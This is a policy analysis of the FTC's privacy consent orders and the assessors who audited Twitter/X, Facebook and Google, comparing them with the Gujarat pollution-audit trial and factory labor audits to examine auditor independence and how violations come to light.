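In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty. According to the FTC chair's statement, the practice had potentially affected more than 140 million users, so the penalty was about a dollar per user. The government alleged that Twitter had violated the FTC Act, the Privacy Shield frameworks for personal data from the European Union and Switzerland, and Part I of the 2011 order. As in the Safari case, the government did not base the penalty on a failure to maintain the required program.

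PwC had given Twitter a clean opinion for each of the three full reporting periods in which the practice continued. It issued reports titled *Independent Assessor's Report on Twitter, Inc.'s Information Security Program* in November 2015, November 2017 and November 2019. PwC signed the last one on November 11, 2019, almost five weeks after Twitter's disclosure. That report concluded that the program had given reasonable assurance that the "security, privacy, confidentiality, and integrity" of nonpublic consumer information "was protected, in all material respects". The advertising use had continued throughout the two years the report covered and stopped five days after that period ended.

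The released text of the 2019 report does not mention the disclosure. PwC may have discussed it in the redacted parts, which include almost everything about Twitter's risks and controls and PwC's tests of them.

### Whether the assessments covered the advertising use

The released reports don't show whether this use fell within the scope of PwC's assessments, because the FTC blacked out each report's list of the types of data that the order covered.

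PwC has a fairly strong argument that the use was outside its scope. The order required PwC to assess the security program but not to check whether Twitter complied with Part I, which the government said Twitter had violated. PwC also wrote that it was not responsible for Twitter's compliance with privacy laws or with "self-regulatory frameworks" the company had promised to follow, which probably excluded the Privacy Shield allegations.

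The wording of the order and of PwC's own opinion suggests that the assessment covered Twitter's own use of the data. Part II required a program to protect the "privacy" of nonpublic consumer information as well as its security, and PwC certified that the program did so. Twitter also had to identify risks of "unauthorized disclosure, misuse, loss, alteration, destruction, or other compromise" of that information. Lawyers could dispute whether "misuse" includes use by the company itself. But X now attributes the problem to engineering decisions that "failed to adequately segregate data", and an assessor of a security program could reasonably have tested whether one internal system could read data that Twitter had collected for another.

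PwC's overview of Twitter described phone numbers and email addresses but did not include them among the details that Twitter displays publicly, so they were probably among the protected data. PwC probably did not test what Twitter's advertising systems did with them. In the 2013–2015 period, Twitter's security committee had a member from "Ad Ops", presumably its advertising operations. The committee met every quarter to review matters such as new products and changes in risk, so that member could have raised the issue. The 2017 report's shorter list of committee members doesn't include anyone from Ad Ops.

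PwC used better criteria here than at Google or Facebook. Twitter based its program on ISO/IEC 27002, a widely used international standard for information security, and added some criteria of its own. This partly answers Gray's objection to criteria written by the company being assessed. But the standard covers matters such as access control, physical security and incident management. PwC described it as a broad set of risks and example controls, from which a company chooses after assessing its own risks. Using an external standard therefore did not ensure that anyone would examine how Twitter itself used the data.

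PwC still needed a reason to sign a clean opinion in November 2019. Twitter had announced its own mistake, unlike Google, which had disputed the press reports in the Safari case. PwC could have written that the advertising use was outside the security program or that it was immaterial. Either explanation would have made clear to the FTC how to read the word "privacy" in the opinion. The 2022 order removed this ambiguity by requiring Twitter to run a privacy program as well.

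### X's argument from the Yeh case

X denies that Twitter deceived anyone. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026) relies on *Yeh v. Twitter*, a proposed class action over the same conduct. A California trial court dismissed the case in May 2024, and an appeals court affirmed the dismissal on January 7, 2026. The appeals court held that Twitter told users "in several distinct provisions" of its privacy policy that it used their email addresses and phone numbers for both security and advertising. In one provision, Twitter said it used contact information to authenticate accounts and also "to market to you as your country's laws allow".

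The California Supreme Court agreed on March 25, 2026, to review the case. According to X, the review concerns only standing, meaning who may sue under the state's unfair competition law, and does not affect the appeals court's reading of the policy. The review was pending when X filed its petition in May.

If the appeals court is right, PwC missed much less than the $150 million penalty suggests. But X overstates the ruling when it calls the disclosure an "adjudicated fact". The court dismissed the case on the pleadings, so there was no trial, and the FTC was not a party. The FTC also applies a somewhat different test, based on whether a reasonable consumer would be misled. Someone who enters a phone number to secure an account saw the on-screen request but may never have opened the privacy policy. The government took a similar view of Upromise's small print.

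X says that users had agreed to the advertising use, but also that Twitter never intended it and "promptly corrected" it. Both can be true, since a policy can permit something a company did by accident. But the second statement makes it harder to argue that the order had no basis.

### EY's clean report and Peiter Zatko's allegations

EY replaced PwC as Twitter's assessor for the period September 13, 2019 to September 12, 2021. In its *Independent Assessor's Transmittal Letter on Twitter's Information Security Program*, dated November 11, 2021, EY agreed with management that Twitter's security controls "meet or exceed the protections required" by the order. As at Google, the assessor said it had not relied on interviews alone. Twitter's security team periodically briefed EY on actual and possible breaches and on dealings with regulators, and EY then considered whether to change its tests.

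Most of the control descriptions in the released copy are blacked out, but the results are visible on some pages. More than 70 entries read "No deviation noted". According to the others, a control did not apply or, in two cases, another control covered the risk. Outsiders can't tell whether the hidden results were equally good.

Less than a year later, Twitter's former security chief, Peiter Zatko, publicly contradicted this account. Zatko, a well-known hacker, had joined Twitter in late 2020, and the company fired him in January 2022, citing poor performance. In a whistleblower complaint and in testimony to the Senate that September, he alleged "egregious deficiencies", called the company a "ticking bomb of security vulnerabilities" and said its lapses threatened national security. Twitter replied that his allegations were "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies" and that monitoring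 systems and background checks controlled access to data. EY declined to comment, citing client confidentiality.

Zatko was in a good position to know. EY's report names him (misspelled as "Zetko") as head of the organization that included information security, so he had overseen security for most of the second half of EY's reporting period. But he also shared responsibility for the program he later condemned, and Twitter had fired him. Whether EY interviewed him isn't public, because EY's list of interviewees is redacted and his representative told Bloomberg Law that he was legally barred from discussing the matter.

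Twitter's general counsel and its chief privacy officer signed the management assertion on which EY gave its opinion. Neither Zatko nor the chief information security officer who reported to him signed it. EY could therefore issue its opinion without a signed statement from the executives who ran security, though this doesn't show that the two signers knew of Zatko's concerns.

Other evidence supports some of what Zatko said. In July 2020, ten months into EY's reporting period, attackers got into Twitter's internal tools and posted from the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and other prominent people. The attack resembled the 2009 hack that had led to the order, though one successful attack does not prove that the whole program was inadequate. Twitter's admission about advertising also shows that it failed for years to keep one set of data out of a system that should not have used it, although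 that problem had almost entirely ended before EY's period began.

Zatko also told senators that the FTC's oversight was like "letting companies grade their own homework". EY's description of its assessment partly supports this. Twitter's management developed the criteria and controls, and EY found the criteria complete for "the risks identified by Twitter's security risk assessment", the same narrow test it had applied at Google. But the comparison is somewhat overstated, because Twitter had based its criteria on an international standard and EY tested the controls itself.

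No comparable public evidence supports his broader claims, such as the threat to national security. The $150 million penalty doesn't confirm them, because it came before his Senate testimony and concerned advertising. Bloomberg assumed his account was right when it wrote in its headline that the auditors "missed" lapses. The public record shows only that EY reported no problems in any result that outsiders can read, and that the person in charge of security for much of the period says there were serious ones.

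### The assessor that resigned

In July 2022 Twitter hired EY again, this time for the first assessment under the new order. Twitter had until November 22 to put the required program in place, and Musk took over less than four weeks before that deadline.

Within weeks of the takeover, half of Twitter's employees had left or lost their jobs, according to the US Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on November 9, and the chief privacy officer resigned the next day. X counted three FTC demand letters in the five months before the takeover and 17 in the months after it, with more than 200 individual demands.

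EY resigned in February 2023. David Roque, the partner in charge of the engagement, explained why in a deposition on June 21. *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes his testimony. EY had planned to start work on site in January 2023, but when it contacted Twitter in December, Twitter said it did not have the resources. EY asked again at least weekly, and in February Twitter proposed March 15. Roque doubted that this left enough time to assess every control before the consent order's deadline.

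The departures had also left few people to help with the assessment, and some controls no longer had anyone responsible for them. EY needed a letter from an executive stating that the company had described its program truthfully, and by February it was "wondering" whether anyone would be able to sign one. A firm that relied only on documents might have gone ahead. EY's refusal is some evidence that the accountants' rules can stop an assessor from issuing an opinion without adequate support, at least when a company is in such visible disarray.

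### The testimony about FTC pressure

Roque also testified that he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before EY had started work. He understood that the FTC expected EY to find deficiencies in the program. When an FTC lawyer asked him to confirm that nobody at the agency had directed him to reach a particular conclusion, he answered that there had been "suggestions of what they would expect the outcome to be". According to X's petition, he also said that if EY's report lacked certain findings, EY "should expect the FTC would follow up very significantly".

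At a meeting in January 2023, FTC staff gave EY a list of procedures they expected it to carry out. Roque found this unusual for independent work and said it was "almost as if [they] were giving us components of our audit program to execute". EY saw its job as examining the company's processes and controls, but the staff were asking about "one-offs" and "very specific details".

In its reply to X's motion, the government accused X of "mischaracterizing cherry-picked excerpts" from the deposition. It stressed that EY had quit because of the departures and the lack of support from the company, and argued that the allegations no longer mattered because EY had never produced a report and X had hired another assessor. Swift (2023), in *Twitter's pitched regulatory battle with US FTC revealed in deposition by auditor*, concluded that the testimony showed both chaos at the company and pressure on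 EY. This is the fairest reading of the testimony that the court quotes. Roque said that EY was between "two competing parties" that each wanted a certain outcome.

The list of procedures is easier to defend than the expected findings. The FTC had accepted weak assessments from several companies, and the obvious remedy was to tell the assessor in advance what to examine, as it had arranged with Upromise. Roque's distinction between processes and "one-offs" also helps explain how PwC overlooked Kogan's app at Facebook, so FTC staff were probably right if they wanted EY to test specific incidents.

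Telling an assessor what to find is different. The FTC's staff had good reason to expect deficiencies after so many people responsible for privacy and security had left, and the order required the assessor to look for them. But if the FTC threatened EY with extra scrutiny for a favorable report, a later finding of weaknesses would have been weaker evidence, because nobody could have known whether EY had reached it independently. The accusation rests on one witness's impression of the conversations, but he gave it under oath, and the reasons for resigning that the court quotes do not include the FTC's treatment of his firm.

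The testimony quickly became a political issue. The House Judiciary Committee (2023) wrote to Roque on July 27, asking for information that might help it reform the FTC.

### The court's ruling

On July 13, 2023, X asked the court to end or modify the settlement and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. X claimed that the FTC's investigation had "spiraled out of control and become tainted by bias" (Fortune, 2023). Judge Thomas Hixson rejected the motion in November. He held that the court "lacks the power" to release X from its obligations because they came from the FTC's own administrative order, according to Insurance Journal's *X Corp. Loses Fight to End FTC Privacy Oversight* (2023). He added that he did not understand how he could order the FTC not to depose Musk.

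Hixson denied X relief from the order because he lacked the power to grant it, so the ruling did not clear the FTC of pressuring EY. X had to take its complaint about the FTC to the agency itself.

### FTI's reports and the 2026 petition

On May 15, 2026, X asked the FTC commissioners to set aside the 2022 order or at least terminate it by the end of the year. The FTC Act allows them to reopen an order if changes in fact or law, or the public interest, require it.

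A clean assessment is one of the main pieces of evidence in X's petition. After EY resigned, the FTC approved FTI Consulting as the new assessor, and FTI has completed two assessments. X says the second, which covered May 26, 2023 to May 25, 2025, combined document reviews, interviews, sampling and tests across all of its controls. According to the petition, FTI found that X "implemented and maintained the Program required" by the order and reported no material noncompliance.

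This account comes from X, and it is limited. The order requires the assessor to report gaps or weaknesses as well as instances of material noncompliance. In summarizing FTI's results, X says there was no material noncompliance but does not say there were no gaps or weaknesses. The assessor must also judge how effective the program is, but the passages X quotes mostly concern design and attitude, for example that the security strategy was "reasonably designed" and that X had shown its "commitment" to industry-standard programs. FTI may have reached equally favorable conclusions about effectiveness, but these quotations don't show that it did.

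Protiviti, working under nearly identical terms, had been much more critical of Facebook. X may have had a better program by 2025 than Facebook had in its first six months under the new terms. FTI may also have been more lenient, or X may have quoted it selectively. Outsiders can't tell which of these explains the difference without the full reports. But the comparison suggests that strict terms alone don't guarantee a critical report.

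LifeLock's certificates raised the question of whether a clean report can protect a company from a penalty. X is now trying to use one to get out of an order with 16 years left. If this works, companies will have another reason to prefer a lenient assessor. The commissioners could reduce that danger by checking FTI's evidence before relying on its conclusion.

X says the order has cost it "close to $17 million" so far. That is a little over $4 million a year, or about three cents in total for each of the more than half a billion monthly users it claims. The figure covers the whole order, not just the assessments. X also argues that the order duplicates privacy laws in Europe, California and elsewhere, and that it takes engineers away from work on AI at a group of companies that includes xAI.

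In its petition, X describes itself as a new company whose former executives are gone. Roque gave those same departures as a reason for EY's resignation, which weakens the argument, and X cites his deposition to document them. If X's program is now sound, the evidence has to come from what the company built after they left, so FTI's unpublished reports are central to the case.

X also uses Roque's testimony about the FTC as an example of how officials could abuse the order. Its other example is a December 13, 2022 letter in which FTC staff asked the company to identify every journalist it had given access to internal files. The letter named four of them. There was a plausible privacy reason to ask who could see internal communications, which might contain users' data. It is harder to see why the FTC needed to know who the journalists were and why the company had given them access, and X argues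 that the staff never gave a legitimate reason.

Public comments on the petition were divided. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) supported X and called the FTC's practice of twenty-year monitoring "draconian", particularly where a company had caused little concrete harm. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, found "merit to many of X's arguments". Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, defended the order. It pointed out that the commissioners had approved the order 4–0, that two Republican commissioners had called the action "years in the making", and that Twitter had violated its first order for more than six years. The commissioners cannot learn from these comments whether X's present program works.

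It is unclear whether the FTC has decided on the petition. The cover page lists only two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, and X quotes Ferguson's speeches on free expression to support its case. In June 2026, while the petition was pending, the Supreme Court ruled on the FTC's independence from the president. X's warning that a future administration could use the order to put pressure on a platform should be taken more seriously the more control a president has over the commissioners. But the same control could also let an administration release a company it favors from its order, whatever the assessor had found.

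## Field evidence on who chooses and pays the auditor

The FTC cases can't show whether payment by the company causes clean reports, because almost every assessor was paid that way and there is nothing to compare them with. Results also varied among company-paid assessors. Protiviti, for example, was much harsher on Facebook than PwC had usually been. Better evidence comes from a randomized trial of pollution auditors in India and an analysis of almost 17,000 labor audits of factories.

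### Gujarat's pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered outside audits of heavily polluting plants, because government inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. Each plant hired and paid a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

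Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates over inaccurate reports. Despite these formal safeguards, nobody involved trusted the results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The board's review of the reports was mostly a formality, and industry unsuccessfully asked the court to scrap the audits because the board did not follow up on them.

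The researchers and the board ran a two-year trial in 2009 and 2010 with all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small margin. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck, but the visits were unannounced.

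In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant $p$, the researchers calculated

$$\delta_p = \frac{\text{audit reading} - \text{recheck reading}}{\text{standard deviation of recheck readings}}$$

They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. An auditor who matched the rechecks scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

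### Reported and actual violations

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of the plants, while the rechecks found only 19% in that range. If plants had been aiming just under the limit to save money, the recheck readings would have clustered there too.

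Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely, but they did not stop entirely. For particulates, they still put 39% of plants just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

The result probably isn't explained by more honest firms being keener to join the new scheme. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new rules. A stricter comparison, of each firm's readings with the rechecks, found a difference in the same direction but is less certain (p = 0.12).

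The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network. Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the way the board penalized plants. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate reports changed plants' behavior where a penalty was likely, which is discouraging for privacy assessments because the FTC took 22 months to act on Protiviti's report.

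### A package of changes, later taken apart

The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose the auditor, changing who paid, or adding rechecks. Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package because they had too few plants to test each separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still skip the work, or pass part of the fee back to the plant. Rechecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

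The evidence on the separate parts of the new system is weaker, but it suggests that removing the plant's control over payment was probably not the only thing that mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after one of their clients there had a surprise recheck.

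The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012. They needed the High Court's permission, so the new rules began only in January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organization that helped fund the trial. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would be "double-checked for accuracy". Four years later the on-site rechecks had not started, and officials were reviewing the reports themselves.

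| | Old system | Trial | Policy since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment | Random assignment by software |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central pool pays a flat fee | The plant pays a fixed fee |
| On-site rechecks | Very little oversight | 20% of readings | None as of 2019 |
| Pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | Not among the changes approved in 2012 |

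Plants in Gujarat thus still pay for their audits but can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. It is hard to say whether this is enough, because without rechecks the board lacks the measurements that exposed the earlier false reports.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme, but 3ie found that neither had adopted one. On August 29, 2025, the central government issued national rules for environmental audits. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign projects through "a randomized selection process" and bar auditors with financial, professional or family ties to a project. Law and Other Things' legal commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors'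 credibility.

### Factory labor audits

Many international brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for problems such as child labor, excessive hours and blocked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 of these audits, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The data came from one of the world's largest supply-chain auditing firms, which asked to remain anonymous.

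The researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, could not explain the results. They also adjusted for changes over time, the number of auditors, whether the visit was announced, and the number of earlier audits.

The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Audits recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did, a difference of about 0.6. They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, and 0.14 more violations for each additional in-house training course that the best-trained team member had taken. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference.

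This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial in two ways. Nobody rechecked the factories, so a lower count could in principle be more accurate. The payer also was not chosen at random. The buyer usually decided who paid, and might have let suppliers it trusted more pay for their own audits, although the researchers' interviews gave no sign that a factory's record influenced the decision.

The 8% gap may also understate the problem. Every audit came from the same firm, so the study can't show what happens when a factory switches to a more lenient one. Plants in Gujarat could switch, and so could companies under most FTC orders, as long as the new assessor had the required credentials.

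The result on returning auditors is also relevant, since PwC assessed Facebook four times in a row. But it concerns individual auditors, and Short and colleagues recommend rotating staff rather than firms. Gujarat's old three-year limit evidently did not keep its auditors honest. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, describes the evidence on mandatory rotation as mixed and notes that auditors gain expertise as they get to know a client.

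### Whether reputation restrains auditors

Accountants have long answered these worries by pointing to their reputations. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?*, Philip Laskawy, a former global chairman of Ernst & Young (now EY), described independence as a state of mind. He said that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because "the reputation of their firm is too important". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, makes a similar argument about the auditors who would do this work, but also warns that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

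In theory, reputation might restrain only some auditors. McLennan and Park describe a model in which auditors with a reputation for honesty refuse bribes and charge higher fees, while the others accept bribes because refusing would not earn them that reputation.

In Gujarat, where plants chose their own auditors, reputation kept some honest audit firms in business but did not make the typical audit reliable. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 of these firms. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. The most accurate firms were close to unbiased, while the worst under-reported by 1.5 standard deviations. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. The more accurate auditor's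 clients also faced about 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best guess was that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors as a signal to the pollution board, whose head said it knew which auditors were good.

PwC and EY have far more to lose than a small audit firm in Surat, and Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation should be a stronger check on auditors in a market with a few large firms. But they doubt it is enough without regulatory oversight. They cite, for example, research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

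The factory study is a fairer test for large firms, and its results are more favorable to the profession. Payment had a modest effect, as one would expect if reputation and professional discipline restrained auditors most of the time. The benefit of training also supports the idea that discipline restrains auditors, although training may simply help them notice more.

Reputation can keep auditors careful only if someone finds out which ones are careless. The Gujarat board apparently knew, but the FTC redacted its privacy assessments so heavily that outsiders could hardly tell.

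### Why a smokestack is easier to recheck

Most of what the Gujarat trial achieved depended on a second team being able to repeat a reading with the same technology and compare it with a legal limit. A privacy program has no equivalent reading, so two competent assessors can disagree about whether its controls are adequate without either being lenient. Even in factory audits, where auditors mark each item as a violation or not, the count depends on who the auditors are. Mixed teams of men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, a gap almost as large as the one linked to payment.

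Carbon offsets are closer to privacy programs in this respect. An offset credit represents emissions that a project supposedly prevented, and nobody can measure what would have happened without the project. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, write that more than 80% of issued credits may not reflect real reductions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025), they conclude that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they inspect can't vouch for the credits, partly because of "an unconscious bias" toward the client. *Beyond the Headlines*, the offset registry Verra's response to a related paper, objects that the researchers picked 95 of 2,485 projects, already knowing that those 95 had overstated their credits. This is a good reason not to use the sample to estimate how often auditors fail, but it doesn't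 explain why auditors approved those 95 projects.

Gujarat's incentives are hard to copy, as one proposal for carbon offsets shows. According to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), the ratings firm Renoster has suggested choosing offset auditors at random, paying them from a global fund, and giving them bonuses for detecting exaggerated claims. Random selection and central payment resemble the Gujarat trial, but the bonuses don't, because Gujarat's auditors earned more for matching an independent measurement. A bonus for finding faults would reward auditors for exaggerating them. A regulator that signals which findings it expects, as an EY partner felt the FTC had done at Twitter, creates a similar problem.

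Some of the facts behind an assessor's judgment are easier to check than the judgment itself. The Wall Street Journal repeated Jonathan Mayer's test of Google's cookies on 100 websites, and the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of Google's privacy program. A second firm could similarly rerun a sample of an assessor's tests, or an AI developer's tests of a model, and catch invented or misreported results. The firm could not determine by rerunning tests whether the program as a whole was good enough.

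## How the violations came to light, and what that shows about the assessments

Engineering colleges reran the tests in Gujarat, but no second firm reran those behind the FTC assessments. The best evidence of what the assessors missed therefore comes from violations that surfaced some other way. The table compares those cases with two in which the assessor found the problem. The delay runs from the start of the conduct or the order, whichever came later, until someone outside the company and its assessor learned of the problem.

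| Case | Assessment for the period | In scope? | What the report said | Who brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Safari tracking | PwC, 2012 | Partly | Clean | A graduate student and the Wall Street Journal | Under 4 months |
| LifeLock: weak security | The order's own assessments, plus card-security certificates | Yes; certificates only partly | Assessments unknown; certificates clean | A whistleblower | At most 15 months |
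| Upromise: toolbar tracking | Fishnet, 2013 and later | Yes | Barely mentioned the toolbar | Apparently FTC staff | Up to 4 years |
| Facebook: app developers' access to data | PwC, 2013, 2015 and 2017 | Yes | Clean | Journalists | 1–2 years for Cambridge Analytica |
| Twitter: security details used for ads | PwC, 2015, 2017 and 2019 | Disputed | Clean | Twitter | Over 6 years |
| Twitter: poor security (alleged by its former security chief) | EY, 2021 | Yes | Clean | A whistleblower | Unclear |
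| Facebook: coding errors in Messenger Kids and in the 90-day limit on apps | PwC, 2019, for part of the time | Probably | Unfinished but critical; public accounts mention neither error | Facebook | 13 and 26 months |
| Facebook: unchecked device makers (never charged) | PwC, 2013 | Yes | Clean, with a warning | PwC | Under 1 year |
| Facebook: gaps in its new privacy program | Protiviti, 2021 | Yes | Many gaps | Protiviti | 8 months |

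The government alleged seven of these violations, counting the two coding errors separately and excluding the program gaps that Protiviti reported. No assessor was the first to expose any of the seven. Journalists or researchers exposed two, a whistleblower exposed one, FTC staff apparently exposed one, and the companies disclosed the other three.

Some of these attributions are uncertain because, as Gray notes, the FTC has been reluctant to say what sparks its investigations. MLex credits press reports for both the Google case and the 2019 Facebook case, while the Daily Herald says privacy groups prodded the FTC to act against Google. Both accounts of the Google case could be right.

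Companies brought more of the violations to light themselves than the criticism of the assessments would suggest. Meta (2024) says it found the Messenger Kids group-chat error on June 12, 2019, fixed it within a day, and told the FTC about both it and the video-call error on July 15. It says the two errors are known to have affected fewer than 10,000 children, about half of one percent of the app's users. It reported the error in the 90-day limit within two weeks of finding it. These disclosures don't show how many other errors companies found and didn't report.

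### Four steps from violation to remedy

An assessment can correct a violation only if four things happen. The violation must be in scope, the assessor must detect it, the assessor must report it, and someone with power over the company must act. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{in scope}) \times P(\text{detected}) \times P(\text{reported}) \times P(\text{acted on})$$

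Each probability here assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If, for illustration, each step worked 70% of the time, assessments would correct about 24% of violations. Making any one step perfect would raise that to only 34%.

The Upromise assessments failed because their scope was too narrow. The order required an assessment of the toolbar, but Fishnet's reports barely covered it. A narrow scope may also explain why PwC missed Twitter's use of phone numbers for advertising.

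Facebook's controls on app developers were within the scope of PwC's assessments, and PwC tested them but failed to detect how little they did. Gray cites a Guardian interview with Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook employee who had tried in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use the company's contractual right to audit developers. PwC could have asked how often Facebook had used that right. Facebook also allegedly withheld how leniently it treated developers who brought in money, so it was partly responsible for PwC's failure.

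The clearest failures to report are three clean opinions that PwC issued after the problems were already public. They came four months after the Safari findings, sixteen months after the Guardian's article on Cambridge Analytica and almost five weeks after Twitter's own announcement. PwC may have discussed these matters in redacted passages, but it did not qualify its opinions. Chris Hoofnagle, quoted in the Daily Herald, similarly observed that Google's first assessment contained "not a whiff of noncompliance", although Google was accused in the same period of snooping on internet traffic and scanning emails. LifeLock's card-security auditor seems to have gone further, since he had a list of unrepaired flaws and was apparently willing to accept plans to fix them.

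In 2013 PwC warned that Facebook wasn't properly checking on the device makers it worked with, and the FTC received the warning. Facebook then replaced that control with an easier one, and there is no public sign that the FTC objected.

Protiviti's 2021 report also reached the last step, though the FTC took 22 months to propose changes to Meta's order. Its staff began work much sooner. According to Meta, they sent 15 letters containing more than 530 requests between August 2021 and May 2022, and Meta produced nearly 30,000 pages of source material. Meta then heard nothing for almost a year. The staff evidently read the report closely, and much of the delay came after they had gathered their evidence.

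The process failed at different steps in these cases, so each reform would have helped with only some of them. If the FTC had approved the scope in advance, it could have made Fishnet examine the toolbar, but this would not have helped with Facebook's developers, who were already in scope. An auditor whom LifeLock had not chosen might have insisted on repairs, but independence would not have given PwC the evidence that Facebook withheld. A larger FTC staff could have followed up the warning about device makers, but PwC never gave one about Cambridge Analytica.

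The steps also influence one another, which the simple product leaves out. An assessor who expects the regulator to question a report has more reason to test carefully. The polluting plants in Gujarat likewise responded to accurate audits mainly where a penalty was likely. Reforms made together could therefore achieve more than the simple product implies.

### Oversight "on the cheap"

William Kovacic, a former Republican commissioner, blamed the arrangement on underfunding. He said in the Daily Herald in 2018 that the country could either pay for proper oversight or settle for a cheap version, and that "we've been trying to do it on the cheap".

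The FTC's staffing and funding figures support his account. The division that handled most of its privacy cases had a staff of 50 in 2012. In April 2019 the FTC's chairman, Joe Simons, told Congress that about 40 employees worked full-time on privacy and data security. The two figures may not cover the same staff, but neither is large for an agency overseeing Google, Facebook, Twitter and much of the rest of the economy. Britain's data protection regulator had about 500 employees at the time, though it also handles freedom-of-information complaints. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, wrote in 2018 that the FTC's funding had fallen 5% since 2010. It also cited Jessica Rich, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, as saying the agency could not afford salaries that would attract technologists from private companies.

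Outside assessments were attractive partly because the companies paid for them. In the abstract reproduced by Public Citizen, Hoofnagle adds that regulators turn to monitoring because their fines are too small to matter to the largest companies. He cites France's €150,000 fine against Google in 2014. But monitoring must be good to make up for weak fines, and good monitoring costs the regulator money too. Gray points to the Department of Health and Human Services, which hired the accounting firm KPMG in 2011 to develop protocols for health-privacy audits and help carry them out. She thought the FTC could not afford a similar contract without extra money or permission from Congress.

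But a shortage of staff explains only part of the FTC's record. The agency made more than 530 requests to Meta in nine months and sent Twitter 17 demand letters in the months after Elon Musk took over. Noticing that Upromise's report did not cover the toolbar would have taken almost no staff time. The FTC also chose terms that required little of its staff, such as letting Facebook keep its later assessments until someone asked for them. A bigger budget would have helped most if the FTC had also decided to treat the reports as evidence to check.

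### The cases that nobody hears about

The table is a poor sample, and it makes the assessments look nearly useless. These cases are famous mostly because something went wrong. If an assessor's remark led a company to fix a problem quietly, there would usually be no complaint, penalty or news story.

A few such fixes became public by accident. EPIC's request for FTC records revealed that EY had suggested improvements to Google outside its formal report. After Protiviti's first assessment, Meta drew up action plans for every finding. Meta says Protiviti has since confirmed that it dealt with all the findings, in many cases before the first assessment ended. Meta had an interest in saying so, but the FTC also receives Protiviti's reports and could contradict a false account. The public knows about these plans only because the FTC tried to rewrite the order and Meta had to defend itself.

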